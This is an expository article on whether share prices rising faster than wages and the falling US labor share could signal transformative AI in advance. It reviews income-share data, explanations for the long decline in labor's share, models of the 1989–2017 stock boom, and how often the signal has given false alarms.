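# Decoupling of asset prices from labor income as a leading indicator of transformative AI

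## How share prices and wages could signal transformative AI in advance

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some economists reserve the term for AI that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This definition covers what machines can do, not their effect on the economy, and years could pass between AGI and transformative AI. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.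 Other methods that Sarma and colleagues review, such as prediction markets, put AGI in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expect it within one to four years.

Forecasts of transformative AI draw on expert opinion, betting prices and trends in computing power, but the economy itself might also provide evidence. Decoupling occurs when share prices or profits rise while labor income or employment stagnates or falls relative to them. This might happen if AI could soon do most work, because companies would expect to earn more while paying fewer people. Decoupling would be useful to a forecaster if the gap opened before economic growth took off.

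### Who receives the income

National accounts divide gross domestic income, which is everything a country earns in a year, among the people, companies and governments that receive it. In principle it equals gross domestic product (GDP), because whatever one party spends on output another party earns. The labor share is the part employees receive as wages and benefits. It was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

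The labor share depends on which total is used as the denominator. A separate official series, which excludes farms and government and adds an estimate for the work of the self-employed, stood at 52.8% a quarter earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Comparing figures across the two series is an easy mistake to make.

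The capital share is the part of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and land. It includes corporate profits, and the profit share is those profits as a share of total income. DBnomics' *Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income*, a public copy of the official US accounts, also lists depreciation (16.5% in 2024), the income of unincorporated businesses (7.0%) and rent (3.7%). Business owners' income is hard to classify because it mixes pay for the owner's work with a return on the owner's capital.

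When labor's share of income falls, the difference doesn't necessarily go to shareholders. Between 1980 and 2024, labor's share of US income fell by 5.8 percentage points and the profit share rose by 4.8, but rental income also gained 3.0 points, depreciation gained 1.3, and the remainder, mostly interest and taxes on production, shrank. Share prices respond to profits, and only loosely to the capital share as a whole.

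### Why share prices might move first

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Investors value it by adding up the profits they expect and discounting each year's amount, which means marking it down because it arrives later and might not arrive at all. If a company pays out all its profits, and investors expect them to grow at a steady rate g and demand a yearly return r, the sum reduces to a short formula:

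price = next year's profit / (r − g)

Suppose a company is expected to earn $5 a share next year. If investors expect its profits to grow 3% a year and require an 8% annual return, the share is worth 5 / (0.08 − 0.03) = $100. Its valuation multiple, the price divided by next year's profit, is 20. About 62% of the share's value comes from profits more than ten years away. If investors come to believe there is a one-in-five chance that AI will triple profits from the eleventh year on, expected profits in those years rise by 40%. The share price then rises by about 25% (40% of 62%), to $125, before the company's current profits, employment or wages change.

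Sarma and colleagues similarly count capital spending among the more informative inputs to a forecast, because it reflects bets by people with money at stake.

Hiring would plausibly come next. Managers who expect software to take over a task in two years have a reason to leave a vacancy open now, since recruiting and training someone for only two years of work is expensive. Wages and headcounts respond more slowly, as contracts run out and staff leave. The income shares change last, and the public learns of the change later still. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) came out on November 25, eight weeks after the quarter had ended, and raised the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Income shares are revised too. The official labor share for 2024 was revised from 51.9% at the end of 2025 to 51.4% in September 2026, according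 to *Shares of gross domestic income* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' online database. Share prices, by contrast, are public every trading day and are not revised.

Share prices are an imperfect signal because many things besides AI move them. In the example, a fall in the return that investors demand from 8% to 7% would also lift the share to 125 dollars without any news about AI, and someone who sees only the price cannot tell the two causes apart. Faster expected growth from AI may also raise interest rates, which would lower the value of distant profits. Even a real transformation might have little effect on share prices if customers received the gains through competition, the most successful firms were privately owned, or governments taxed the gains away.

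### An identity for share values and pay

One equation helps to keep these influences apart:

share values / labor income = valuation multiple × profit share / labor share

The multiple is share values divided by profits. Profits and total income cancel on the right-hand side, leaving the left-hand side, so the equation is true by arithmetic, whatever the causes. It cannot explain why the ratio moved, but it separates a rise due to higher expectations (the multiple) from a rise due to a different division of today's income (the two income shares).

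This worked example uses official US figures for 1980 and 2024, as they stood at the end of 2025, and assumes that the multiple stays constant. According to FRED, labor's share of gross domestic income fell from 57.7% in 1980 to 51.9% in 2024, while the profit share rose from 6.7% to 11.5%.

| | 1980 | 2024 | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation multiple | unchanged | unchanged | × 1.00 |
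| Profit share | 6.7% | 11.5% | × 1.72 |
| Labor share | 57.7% | 51.9% | × 1.11 |
| Share values / labor income | | | × 1.91 |

Share values would have risen 91% relative to pay over the whole period even if investors had paid the same price for a dollar of profit in both years. The 4.8-point rise in the profit share accounts for about five sixths of that increase (in logarithms, where the two effects add up), and the 5.8-point fall in the labor share accounts for the remaining sixth. The profit share contributed more despite moving fewer points because it started from a much smaller base, so its proportional change was far larger.

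The 91% increase depends on several choices. Rounding the 1980 profit share from 6.7% to 7% lowers it to 83%. Using after-tax profits, which are what shareholders receive, raises it to about 156%, because corporate taxes took 2.7 of the 6.7 percentage points in 1980 but only 2.3 of the 11.5 in 2024.

The starting year matters even more. A chart that begins in 1980 slopes steeply partly because profits were low that year. In 1950, pre-tax profits were 11.7% of income and labor received 53.0%, which is almost exactly the same ratio of profits to pay as in 2024. Shareholders did gain between 1950 and 2024, but the gain came from lower taxes on profits, which were about half of profits in 1950, rather than from a shift of pre-tax income away from workers.

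Actual share prices have also risen because investors pay a higher multiple of profits. The total value of US shares went from 65.5% of GDP in early 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis, to a record 238.4% in the second quarter of 2026 (Peck 2026, *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning*, Axios). In early 2026, labor received 51% of income and profits made up 12.1%, according to a calculation by the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip (cited in Damon 2026, *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar*). By these figures, US shares were worth about 1.2 years of the nation's pay in 2009 and about 4.7 years in 2026, nearly a fourfold rise. The higher multiple contributed a factor of about 2.3, the larger profit share 1.6 and the smaller labor share less than 1.1.

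These numbers are rough because US companies earn money abroad that domestic profits leave out, many profitable firms have no listed shares, and stocks were unusually cheap in 2009. Still, they are consistent with the economist Dean Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026), which describes price-to-earnings ratios close to their record while after-tax profits are a record share of GDP. High expectations now coincide with high current profits, and only the expectations can carry information about an AI transformation that has not yet happened.

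### What a leading indicator must do

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before the event it is meant to forecast. To be useful, it has to move early enough for people to act on it, and it should produce few false alarms and miss few events.

Coming early is the easiest of these requirements to meet and proves the least, because a signal that is always present also comes before every event. Whether decoupling would fail to appear before transformative AI is harder to judge, because nobody has observed such a transformation. Decoupling could be absent if AI raised workers' productivity and pay along with profits, or if investors did not foresee the change.

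Past data can, however, show false alarms. FRED's labor-share and profit-share series run from 1929 to 2024 and contain 86 overlapping ten-year spans. The labor share fell and the profit share rose in 27 of them (31%), including 21 of the 29 spans that began in 1986 or later (72%). It is too early to judge the spans that ended in the last few years, but nothing like transformative growth followed the others within a decade. This test is crude because it ignores share prices and because overlapping spans are not independent. Still, it suggests that in recent decades the income side of decoupling has been closer to normal than unusual in the US economy.

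The likelihood ratio measures how much such a signal should change a forecast. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that transformative AI is near, and assumes that decoupling would appear in 90% of the worlds where it is near and in 60% of the worlds where it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 90 / 60 = 1.5.

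Out of 100 possible worlds, transformative AI is near in 20, and 18 of those show decoupling. It is not near in the other 80, but 48 of those also show decoupling. Transformative AI is therefore near in 18 of the 66 worlds that show decoupling. Observing decoupling raises the probability that transformative AI is near from 20% to only about 27%, even though decoupling appears in 90% of the worlds where it is near.

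The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which is also the number reasonable people could disagree about most. With the 31% rate from the whole period since 1929, the same observation would raise the forecaster's probability that transformative AI is near from 20% to about 42%. With the 72% rate from recent decades, it would raise it to only 24%. For the probability to reach 50%, decoupling would have to appear in no more than about 22% of the worlds where transformative AI is not near.

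Decoupling seems more useful for casting doubt on a forecast of imminent transformative AI than for confirming one, because its absence would be more informative than its presence. Under the original assumptions, 2 of the 20 worlds with transformative AI on the way lack decoupling, compared with 32 of the other 80. Someone who looked for decoupling and found none should therefore lower their probability that transformative AI is on the way from 20% to about 6%.

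Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining imperfect measures, which they argue matters more than finding a definitive one. A second signal with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the 27% to 36% if it were independent of decoupling. The profit share and the labor share are not independent, because they are parts of the same total and one tends to shrink when the other grows. Treating them as two pieces of evidence would mostly count the same evidence twice.

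## The fall in labor's share of US income to its 2026 low

Both official measures of the US labor share reached record lows in 2026. The share had already been falling for two decades before the current AI boom, so anyone treating the lows as a sign of approaching transformative AI first has to explain that earlier decline.

### The record

The better-known series comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release whose labor-share figures cover private businesses outside farming and begin in 1947. In a November 2026 speech, *American Inequality and the Future of AI*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The fall sped up after the pandemic and was especially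 steep over the past year.

Phillips (2026) charted the same data in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and fell 11.1 percentage points to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026. If workers had kept their 2000 share, they would have earned 21% more from the same output in 2026.

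The other series, employees' share of gross domestic income, fell from 51.4% in 2024 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. As International Business Times points out, a smaller share doesn't mean people earn less in dollars, because profits can grow faster than pay. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that corporate profits rose 23% in the year to the third quarter, while nominal GDP rose 6%.

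The two series differ by about three points because they cover different things:

- **Government and nonprofits.** The national accounts value most government services at what they cost to provide, and much of that cost is pay. The nonfarm business series leaves government and nonprofits out, which lowers it.
- **Owner-occupied housing.** The accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and almost none of this income is pay. The nonfarm business series leaves it out too, which raises the series.
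- **The self-employed.** Gross domestic income records what they earn as business income rather than pay, so the estimate that the nonfarm business series adds for their work also raises it.

The nonfarm business series covers about 76% of GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the pay of the self-employed by assuming they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If employees in a sector cost $45 an hour and a self-employed plumber in that sector works 2,000 hours, the agency counts $90,000 as labor income, whether the plumber's business earned $60,000 or $200,000. If it earned $60,000, the plumber's capital income comes out at minus $30,000.

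Labor's share in the nonfarm business sector probably fell again in the third quarter. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, while unit labor costs, or pay per unit of output, fell at a 0.7% rate. When unit labor costs fall, labor's share falls too unless output prices drop at least as fast.

### Explanations for the long decline

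Loukas Karabarbounis' survey *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024) sorts the possible causes into changes in technology and changes in the markets for products, labor and capital. It also documents declines in other countries and various industries, which are hard to explain by US events alone.

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that cheaper machines and other investment goods explained about half of the global fall in labor's share of corporate income. They examined 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. Labor's share trended downward in 42 of them and fell by about five percentage points worldwide. It tended to fall more in countries where the prices of investment goods had fallen more.

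The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. In the standard model, if firms earn no extra profit, the ratio of capital income to labor income is proportional to

(cost of capital / wage)^(1 − σ)

Suppose labor receives 64% of income and capital becomes 35% cheaper relative to wages. The effect on labor's share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) estimates σ at 1.25. At that value, companies buy so much more capital that the ratio of capital income to labor income rises by 11%, and labor's share falls to about 61.5%. If σ is 0.6, companies buy a little more capital but spend less on it overall, and labor's share rises to about 68%. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses data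 on individual US factories to estimate a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing. If that holds for the whole economy, cheaper equipment can't explain the fall in labor's share.

**Automation.** Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoid this problem by modeling production as a list of tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labor's share whatever the value of σ, while new tasks for people raise it. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimates both effects from changes in the labor shares of US industries. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.48% a year and new tasks increased it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35%, a net loss of about 10% over the 30 years.

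This mechanism is the most relevant to transformative AI, which would be automation on a much larger scale. But the method infers automation from whatever fall in an industry's labor share remains after adjusting for wages and the cost of capital, so a rise in monopoly power could look like automation. The measure was, however, higher in industries that had adopted more robots or had more routine jobs to automate.

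**Superstar firms.** The overall labor share can fall even if it stays the same inside every company. Suppose one company pays 50% of its income to workers and its only rival pays 70%. If the first company's share of the market grows from 40% to 60%, their combined labor share falls from 62% to 58%. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), used US census data from 1982 to 2012 and found that most of the decline came from sales moving toward companies with low labor shares. The decline was larger in industries where a few firms had come to dominate.

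A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), estimated markups from the accounts of listed US companies. The average rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, mostly because the highest markups rose. The median barely changed.

If workers received a constant share of costs, this increase in markups would cut labor's share of income by a quarter, for example from 64% to 48%, far more than it actually fell. Overhead costs, which include salaries, also grew, which explains part of the gap. In *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018), James Traina counted marketing and management as production costs and found a much smaller rise in markups.

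Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), found that labor's share fell most in industries where import competition grew most. If this relationship is causal and holds for the whole economy, rising import competition accounts for 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in the payroll share over 25 years. The paper also found little evidence that weaker unions were responsible.

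**Weaker bargaining power.** In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers added up the extra pay that workers receive for belonging to a union or for working at a large firm or in a high-paying industry. This extra pay roughly halved as a share of corporate income between the early 1980s and the 2010s. They argue that the loss is large enough to explain the whole fall in labor's share of income net of depreciation.

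These estimates add up to much more than the decline they are meant to explain, as Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield point out in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022). The studies cover different periods and sectors, and some may be measuring different aspects of the same change. A company that automates its warehouses, for example, might also gain market share, raise its markup and become less dependent on a union. This makes it hard to subtract the known causes and attribute the rest to AI.

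### How much of the fall comes from accounting

Some economists argue that much of the decline reflects the way statisticians classify income.

*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), by Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, examines how the national accounts treat spending on research and software. Statisticians used to count this spending as a running cost, like electricity. They reclassified software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised earlier years to match.

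Suppose a company's output is worth $100, of which it pays $60 to production staff and $10 to researchers. Under the old rule, labor's share was 70%. The new rule counts the research as a product worth $10, so output is $110, the extra $10 goes to the owners, and labor's share is 64%. This adjustment grew as research and software spending increased. Koh and colleagues found that it explained the entire decline in the US labor share in their data, which end before the pandemic.

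The new rule is reasonable, since software written this year often earns money for years afterward. Assigning all of the extra income to owners is debatable, because some of it may reward the people who did the research. Under the rule, when an AI company hires more researchers to build its next model, the accounts record more investment and more income for owners, whether or not the model ever replaces any workers.

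Many US businesses are S corporations, whose profits are taxed only on the owners' personal returns. These profits escape the payroll taxes that apply to wages, so an owner who works in the business has a reason to take a small salary and a large profit. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues found that profits at businesses of this general kind fell by about three quarters after an owner retired or died early, which suggests that most of the profit was pay for the owner's work. Their later paper, *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to labor income being reported as profit in this way. Elsby and colleagues had found a related problem in the nonfarm business series, where the estimated pay of the self-employed accounted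 for about a third of the decline up to that time.

Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) subtracted depreciation from capital's share of income, since money spent replacing worn-out machines doesn't make anyone richer. In large developed economies, the net share fell until the 1970s and then recovered. Its overall increase since 1948 came entirely from housing. Housing affects labor's share of gross domestic income, but it can't explain the fall in the nonfarm business series, which leaves out owner-occupied housing.

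Workers paid partly in company shares are also owners. In *Human Capitalists* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan estimated that share-based pay had grown to more than a third of skilled workers' total compensation, and that counting it removes a large part of the decline in labor's share since the 1980s. The official accounts already include many of these awards, but only when an employee receives the shares or exercises an option, which may be years after doing the work. Workers with share-based pay also benefit directly when share prices rise, so decoupling overstates their losses.

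EconoTimes reports that Barr thinks changes in how income is assigned to labor and capital explain part of the decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. This is compatible with Koh and colleagues' result, because much of the recent drop came after their data end.

### Whether AI caused the recent drop

AI cannot explain most of the fall in labor's share since 2000, because roughly 7 to 10 points of the 11-point decline came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI is a more plausible explanation for the drop over the past year.

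Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the record low largely came before the AI boom. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that these gains came from a decade of ordinary automation, tighter cost control after companies overhired during the pandemic, and capital spending. AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer firms. Daco thinks the share could fall below 50%, since nothing in particular would stop it there.

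Official figures fit Daco's account reasonably well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm business has grown 2.1% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, also describes employers getting more out of existing staff while hiring little, and expects this to reach a limit. By contrast, Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the decline in labor's share at least in part to AI adoption. Neither Daco nor Scheid estimates AI's contribution.

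A simple breakdown of the past year's drop gives more information. Labor's share can be written as

labor share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

Labor's share falls when output per hour or prices rise faster than pay. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, most of the fall should come from output per hour. The table applies the formula to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 figures for the business sector, which includes farms.

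| Change over six months | Q2 to Q4 2025 | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and benefits | +2.4% | +1.2% |
| Output per hour | +1.7% | +0.4% |
| Price of output | +1.7% | +3.0% |
| Labor share (proportional change) | −1.0% | −2.2% |

About two thirds of the year's fall came in the first half of 2026, when output per hour hardly grew. Prices rose 3% in those six months and pay did not keep up. Roytburg attributes that spring and summer's inflation to oil, and higher oil prices raise the income of US oil companies without a matching rise in wages. Baker calculates that fossil fuel profits in the second quarter of 2026 were 590% higher than in 2019, compared with increases of 303% in computers and electronics, 292% in chemicals (largely drugs) and 270% in information services.

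AI may still have played a role. Demand for data centers may have pushed up chip and electricity prices, and fear of being replaced may have made workers less willing to ask for raises. But the figures for early 2026 look more like an ordinary burst of inflation than mass automation. If oil was the main cause, the labor share should recover somewhat as pay catches up with prices. If AI was the main cause, the share should keep falling while output per hour rises quickly.

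Output per hour grew 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, which fits the second pattern better. But one quarter is weak evidence because the growth rate is very noisy. It fell from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6% in the fourth.

Studies that try to isolate AI's effect on the labor share have so far found it to be small. *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) compared regions of Europe by the number of AI patents they had produced since 2000. Each doubling of a region's AI innovation went with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in its labor share. The paper attributed to AI a total decline of 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average share of 52%. Patents measure where people invent AI, though, and companies elsewhere can use it too.

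In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard measured chatbot use directly. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and journalists, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had no measurable change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Both studies use data from before the widespread use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they provide little evidence about what happened in 2026.

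AI could also lower the labor share without replacing workers. A boom in AI spending shifts income toward chip designers and cloud companies, which earn high profits with relatively few employees. A fall of this kind would mostly be a sign of how much companies are willing to invest in AI, which share prices already reflect.

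## The US stock boom of 1989 to 2017

Share values grew faster than pay and output for almost three decades before the current AI boom. Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025) report in *How the Wealth Was Won* that the total value of shares in US corporations, per person and after inflation, rose by an average of 7.2% a year from 1989 to 2017. In an October 2020 draft, they reported that corporate output grew 3.9% a year and total share values 1.6% a year from 1966 to 1988, while from 1989 to 2017 output growth fell to 2.6% and growth in share values rose to 7.5%.

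Workers' share of corporate net value added fell from 72.7% in early 1989 to 67.7% at the end of 2017, while after-tax profits rose from 8.9% to 17.4% of net value added. This measure is what corporations produce minus what they buy from others and the wear on their equipment. Profits gained more percentage points than workers lost mainly because the profit figure includes earnings from foreign subsidiaries, which are not part of US output.

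Share values rose to about 3.4 times their 1989 level relative to corporate output, and about 3.7 times relative to corporate pay. The profit share nearly doubled, which accounts for roughly half of the rise relative to pay. A higher valuation multiple accounts for most of the rest, and the fall in the labor share accounts for about a twentieth.

This arithmetic can't show what share values would have been if the profit share had stayed at 8.9%, because that depends on how much of the extra profit reaches shareholders, how long investors expect it to last, and whether it changes the risk of owning shares.

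### How the model works

Greenwald and colleagues built a model with two groups. Shareholders live on what companies pay out, while workers live on wages and own no shares. This is a simplification, but the top 5% of stockholders own 76% of the market's value, and about half of US households own no shares at all.

Four influences drive share values in the model. Nobody can observe them directly in full, so Greenwald and colleagues inferred them from seven data series covering 1952 to 2017:

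- The profit share comes from the national accounts.
- The real interest rate on safe short-term debt comes from Treasury bill yields minus expected inflation, and from professional forecasters' predictions of its average over the next ten years.
- Output growth comes from the national accounts and from forecasters' ten-year predictions.
- The price of risk is the extra return investors demand for bearing a given amount of risk. It comes from the ratio of share values to output and, for 1996 to 2012, from the prices of stock options.

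Each influence has a slow part and a fast part, because share prices should respond mostly to changes that last. The forecasts help separate the two. If the short-term interest rate falls by two percentage points but forecasters lower their forecast of its ten-year average by only half a point, most of the fall is probably temporary.

Slow shifts in the profit share are estimated to take more than 18 years to fade by half, compared with about five years for slow shifts in real interest rates. Because interest rate shifts fade sooner, they have less effect on share prices.

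The model matches the value of US shares exactly in every quarter, so the price of risk accounts for whatever profits, growth and interest rates do not explain, including the model's errors. The profit share follows the data, and the model does not explain why it rose.

### Why a small loss for workers can double payouts

The model assumes that companies have to reinvest about 6% of their output to keep growing, whatever their profits. Shareholders receive only what is left:

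payouts / output = profit share − 6%

Suppose companies produce $100, of which $73 goes to workers, $15 goes to taxes and interest, and $12 is profit. Companies invest $6 of the profit and pay the other $6 to shareholders. If $6 then moves from workers to profits and investment stays the same, workers' pay falls 8% to $67, profits rise 50% to $18, and payouts to shareholders double to $12. Greenwald and colleagues call this the leverage effect.

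A higher profit share also makes shares safer in the model. When profits are 8% of output, a rise to 10% doubles payouts from 2% to 4% of output. When profits are 16%, the same proportional rise, to 20%, lifts payouts by only 40%, from 10% to 14%. Shareholders' income becomes less sensitive to swings in the profit share, so they accept a lower return and pay more for the same payouts.

### What drove the boom

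Greenwald and colleagues measured each influence by letting it move as estimated while holding the other three at their starting values. The table gives each influence's contribution to the rise in real share values per person, and the factor by which it alone would have multiplied those values from 1989 to 2017.

| Influence | 1952–1988 | 1989–2017 | 90% range, 1989–2017 | Effect on its own, 1989–2017 |
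|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income shifted to shareholders | −18% | 40% | 19% to 66% | × 1.95 |
| Economic growth | 108% | 25% | 19% to 30% | × 1.51 |
| Lower price of risk | 26% | 21% | −5% to 43% | × 1.41 |
| Interest rates | −16% | 14% | 10% to 19% | × 1.27 |
| Total rise | × 2.5 | × 5.3 | | |

A fivefold rise over 29 years compounds to about 5.9% a year. The 7.2% is presumably a simple average of yearly changes, which is higher than the compound rate when prices are volatile.

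Economic growth alone would have raised share values by more than they rose from 1952 to 1988, but a shift of income toward workers and higher interest rates held them back. After 1989, interest rates fell and income shifted toward shareholders. Most of that income came from workers, and a smaller part came from foreign subsidiaries.

The starting year affects these results. Greenwald and colleagues chose 1989 by eye, because the trend in the profit share changed sharply around then. The profit share was also unusually low then, having fallen from 15.3% in 1966, so part of the later rise was a recovery. From 1952 to 2017, growth explains 53% of the increase in share values and shifted income only 19%. For periods that begin after about 2010, shifted income explains almost nothing, because the profit share had stopped rising. Share values kept climbing, but in the model, most of that increase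 comes from the price of risk.

### How much the estimate depends on the model

The contribution of shifted income was larger in earlier versions of the paper. Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald (2019), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, put it at 54%, using data for nonfinancial corporations only. The October 2020 draft covered all corporations and put it at 43%, which fell to 29% when Greenwald and colleagues removed the link between the profit share and risk. Economic growth contributed 24% or 25% in every version. The finding that share values grew much faster than the economy is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how the remaining three quarters divides among other causes.

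**Interest rates.** *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends* (Farhi and Gourio, 2018) and *Competition, Markups, and Predictable Returns* (Corhay, Kung and Schmid, 2020) give falling interest rates a crucial role. Both compare two long-run states of the economy, which treats the fall in rates as permanent.

A fall in the required return raises share prices much more if investors expect it to last. In the earlier example of a $100 share, a permanent drop in the required return from 8% to 7% raised the price to $125. If investors instead expect the return to go back to 8% after five years, the price rises to only about $104.

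Greenwald and colleagues tested this by making changes in interest rates almost permanent in their model. Interest rates then explained 74% of the rise in share values instead of 14%, and the price of risk went from adding 21% to subtracting 35%. The contribution of income shifted to shareholders hardly changed, at 37%. They prefer their original estimate because past swings in real rates faded within about ten years, and because it matches what forecasters expected at the time. They accept that their model would understate the role of interest rates if the economy had undergone a lasting change.

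How long investors expected high profits to last is harder to determine. In a simpler calculation that ignores risk, Greenwald and colleagues varied how much of a change in the profit share persists from one quarter to the next. At 98%, higher payouts explain 30% of the rise in share values relative to output. At 99% they explain 47%, at 99.5% they explain 65%, and if the change is permanent they explain slightly more than all of it. A standard statistical test could not rule out the permanent case.

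Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri (2025) come close to the permanent case in *Reconciling Macroeconomics and Finance for the U.S. Corporate Sector*. They compare the value of US corporations since 1929 with their free cash flow, the cash left for investors after wages, taxes and investment. A fixed multiple of about 31 times free cash flow tracks the slow movements in corporate value fairly well. They conclude that expected payments to owners drove most of the changes in value, while changes in the return investors expected played a smaller role. They attribute the extra cash mostly to income beyond what workers and physical capital earn, such as monopoly profit.

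Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026), in *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, argue that a falling labor share combined with weak investment raises the ratio of share prices to profits even if investors' expectations about growth and returns stay the same. On their account, a higher ratio need not mean that investors expect faster growth or lower returns. The paper supports the view that income shifted from labor to shareholders was important to the boom, but it attributes less of the boom to changes in the price of risk.

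A rising price-to-profit ratio is weaker evidence of investor optimism than it first appears, as the leverage example shows. Suppose investors always pay 25 times payouts. The shares are worth $150 when profits are $12 and payouts are $6, and $300 when profits are $18 and payouts are $12. The price-to-profit ratio rises from 12.5 to 16.7, although investors are no more optimistic.

**Unmeasured assets.** Others attribute the boom to intangible assets that the national accounts miss, such as brands and know-how. Atkeson and colleagues object that estimates of these assets show no upward trend relative to output over the past decade or more, and that missing them wouldn't change free cash flow. If a company spends $10 building a brand and statisticians record it as a running cost, measured profit and investment are both $10 too low, so the cash left over is the same.

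Horwich (2026), in *From price-to-earnings to “free cash flow”*, a Minneapolis Fed article about this research, reports that free cash flow has risen by about 8% of corporate output since the early 1980s, matched by an equal fall in labor's share. Some of the shift could reflect companies paying skilled employees in shares. Greenwald and colleagues accept that official pay figures may miss some of this pay, but argue that this would change who benefited from the higher profit share, not how much it raised share values.

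More data may not end the disagreement about what drives stock prices. Atkeson, Perri and Heathcote (2026) show in *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices* that the answer depends almost entirely on whether expected returns vary over very long periods, which a century of annual data can't establish precisely.

### What the boom implies for forecasting

A forecaster in the 1990s who treated a widening gap between share values and pay as a sign of transformative AI would have predicted its arrival and had reason to keep doing so until 2017, but economic growth slowed instead. Whatever caused the boom, it is a false positive for any rule based only on the gap.

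One could object that computers were already replacing some workers in those years, so the gap may have been an early stage of the same process. Even if so, a signal that appears several decades in advance would be of little use in predicting whether the transformation will come in 2030 or 2060.

The boom counts as one false positive rather than 29 yearly ones, and a persistent gap should change a forecast only once. Applying the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.5 in 1997, 2007 and 2017 would raise a 20% forecast to 46%, even though the second and third readings mostly repeat the first. The high false-alarm rate for the income shares since 1986 also comes largely from this boom, so it is not separate evidence.

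Looking for a faster shift would not obviously make transformative AI easier to detect. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that the fast-moving part of a change in the profit share shrinks by half in about 16 months. Sudden moves have usually been poor guides to the long run, which is a reason for caution about the sharp fall in labor's share since 2024.

A rule that also required faster expected growth would have avoided a false alarm on this evidence. Between 1989 and 2017, changes in growth, including forecasters' expectations for the next ten years, slightly reduced share values relative to output. However, the rule would also miss a transformation that forecasters failed to foresee.

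Running the same model on today's market could be misleading. Investors in the model always expect the profit share to drift back toward its average. If real investors now expect AI to raise profits to a lasting new high, the model can't represent that belief, which would mostly show up as a lower price of risk. The model treats the technology boom of the late 1990s this way, although many investors then expected large future profits from the internet.

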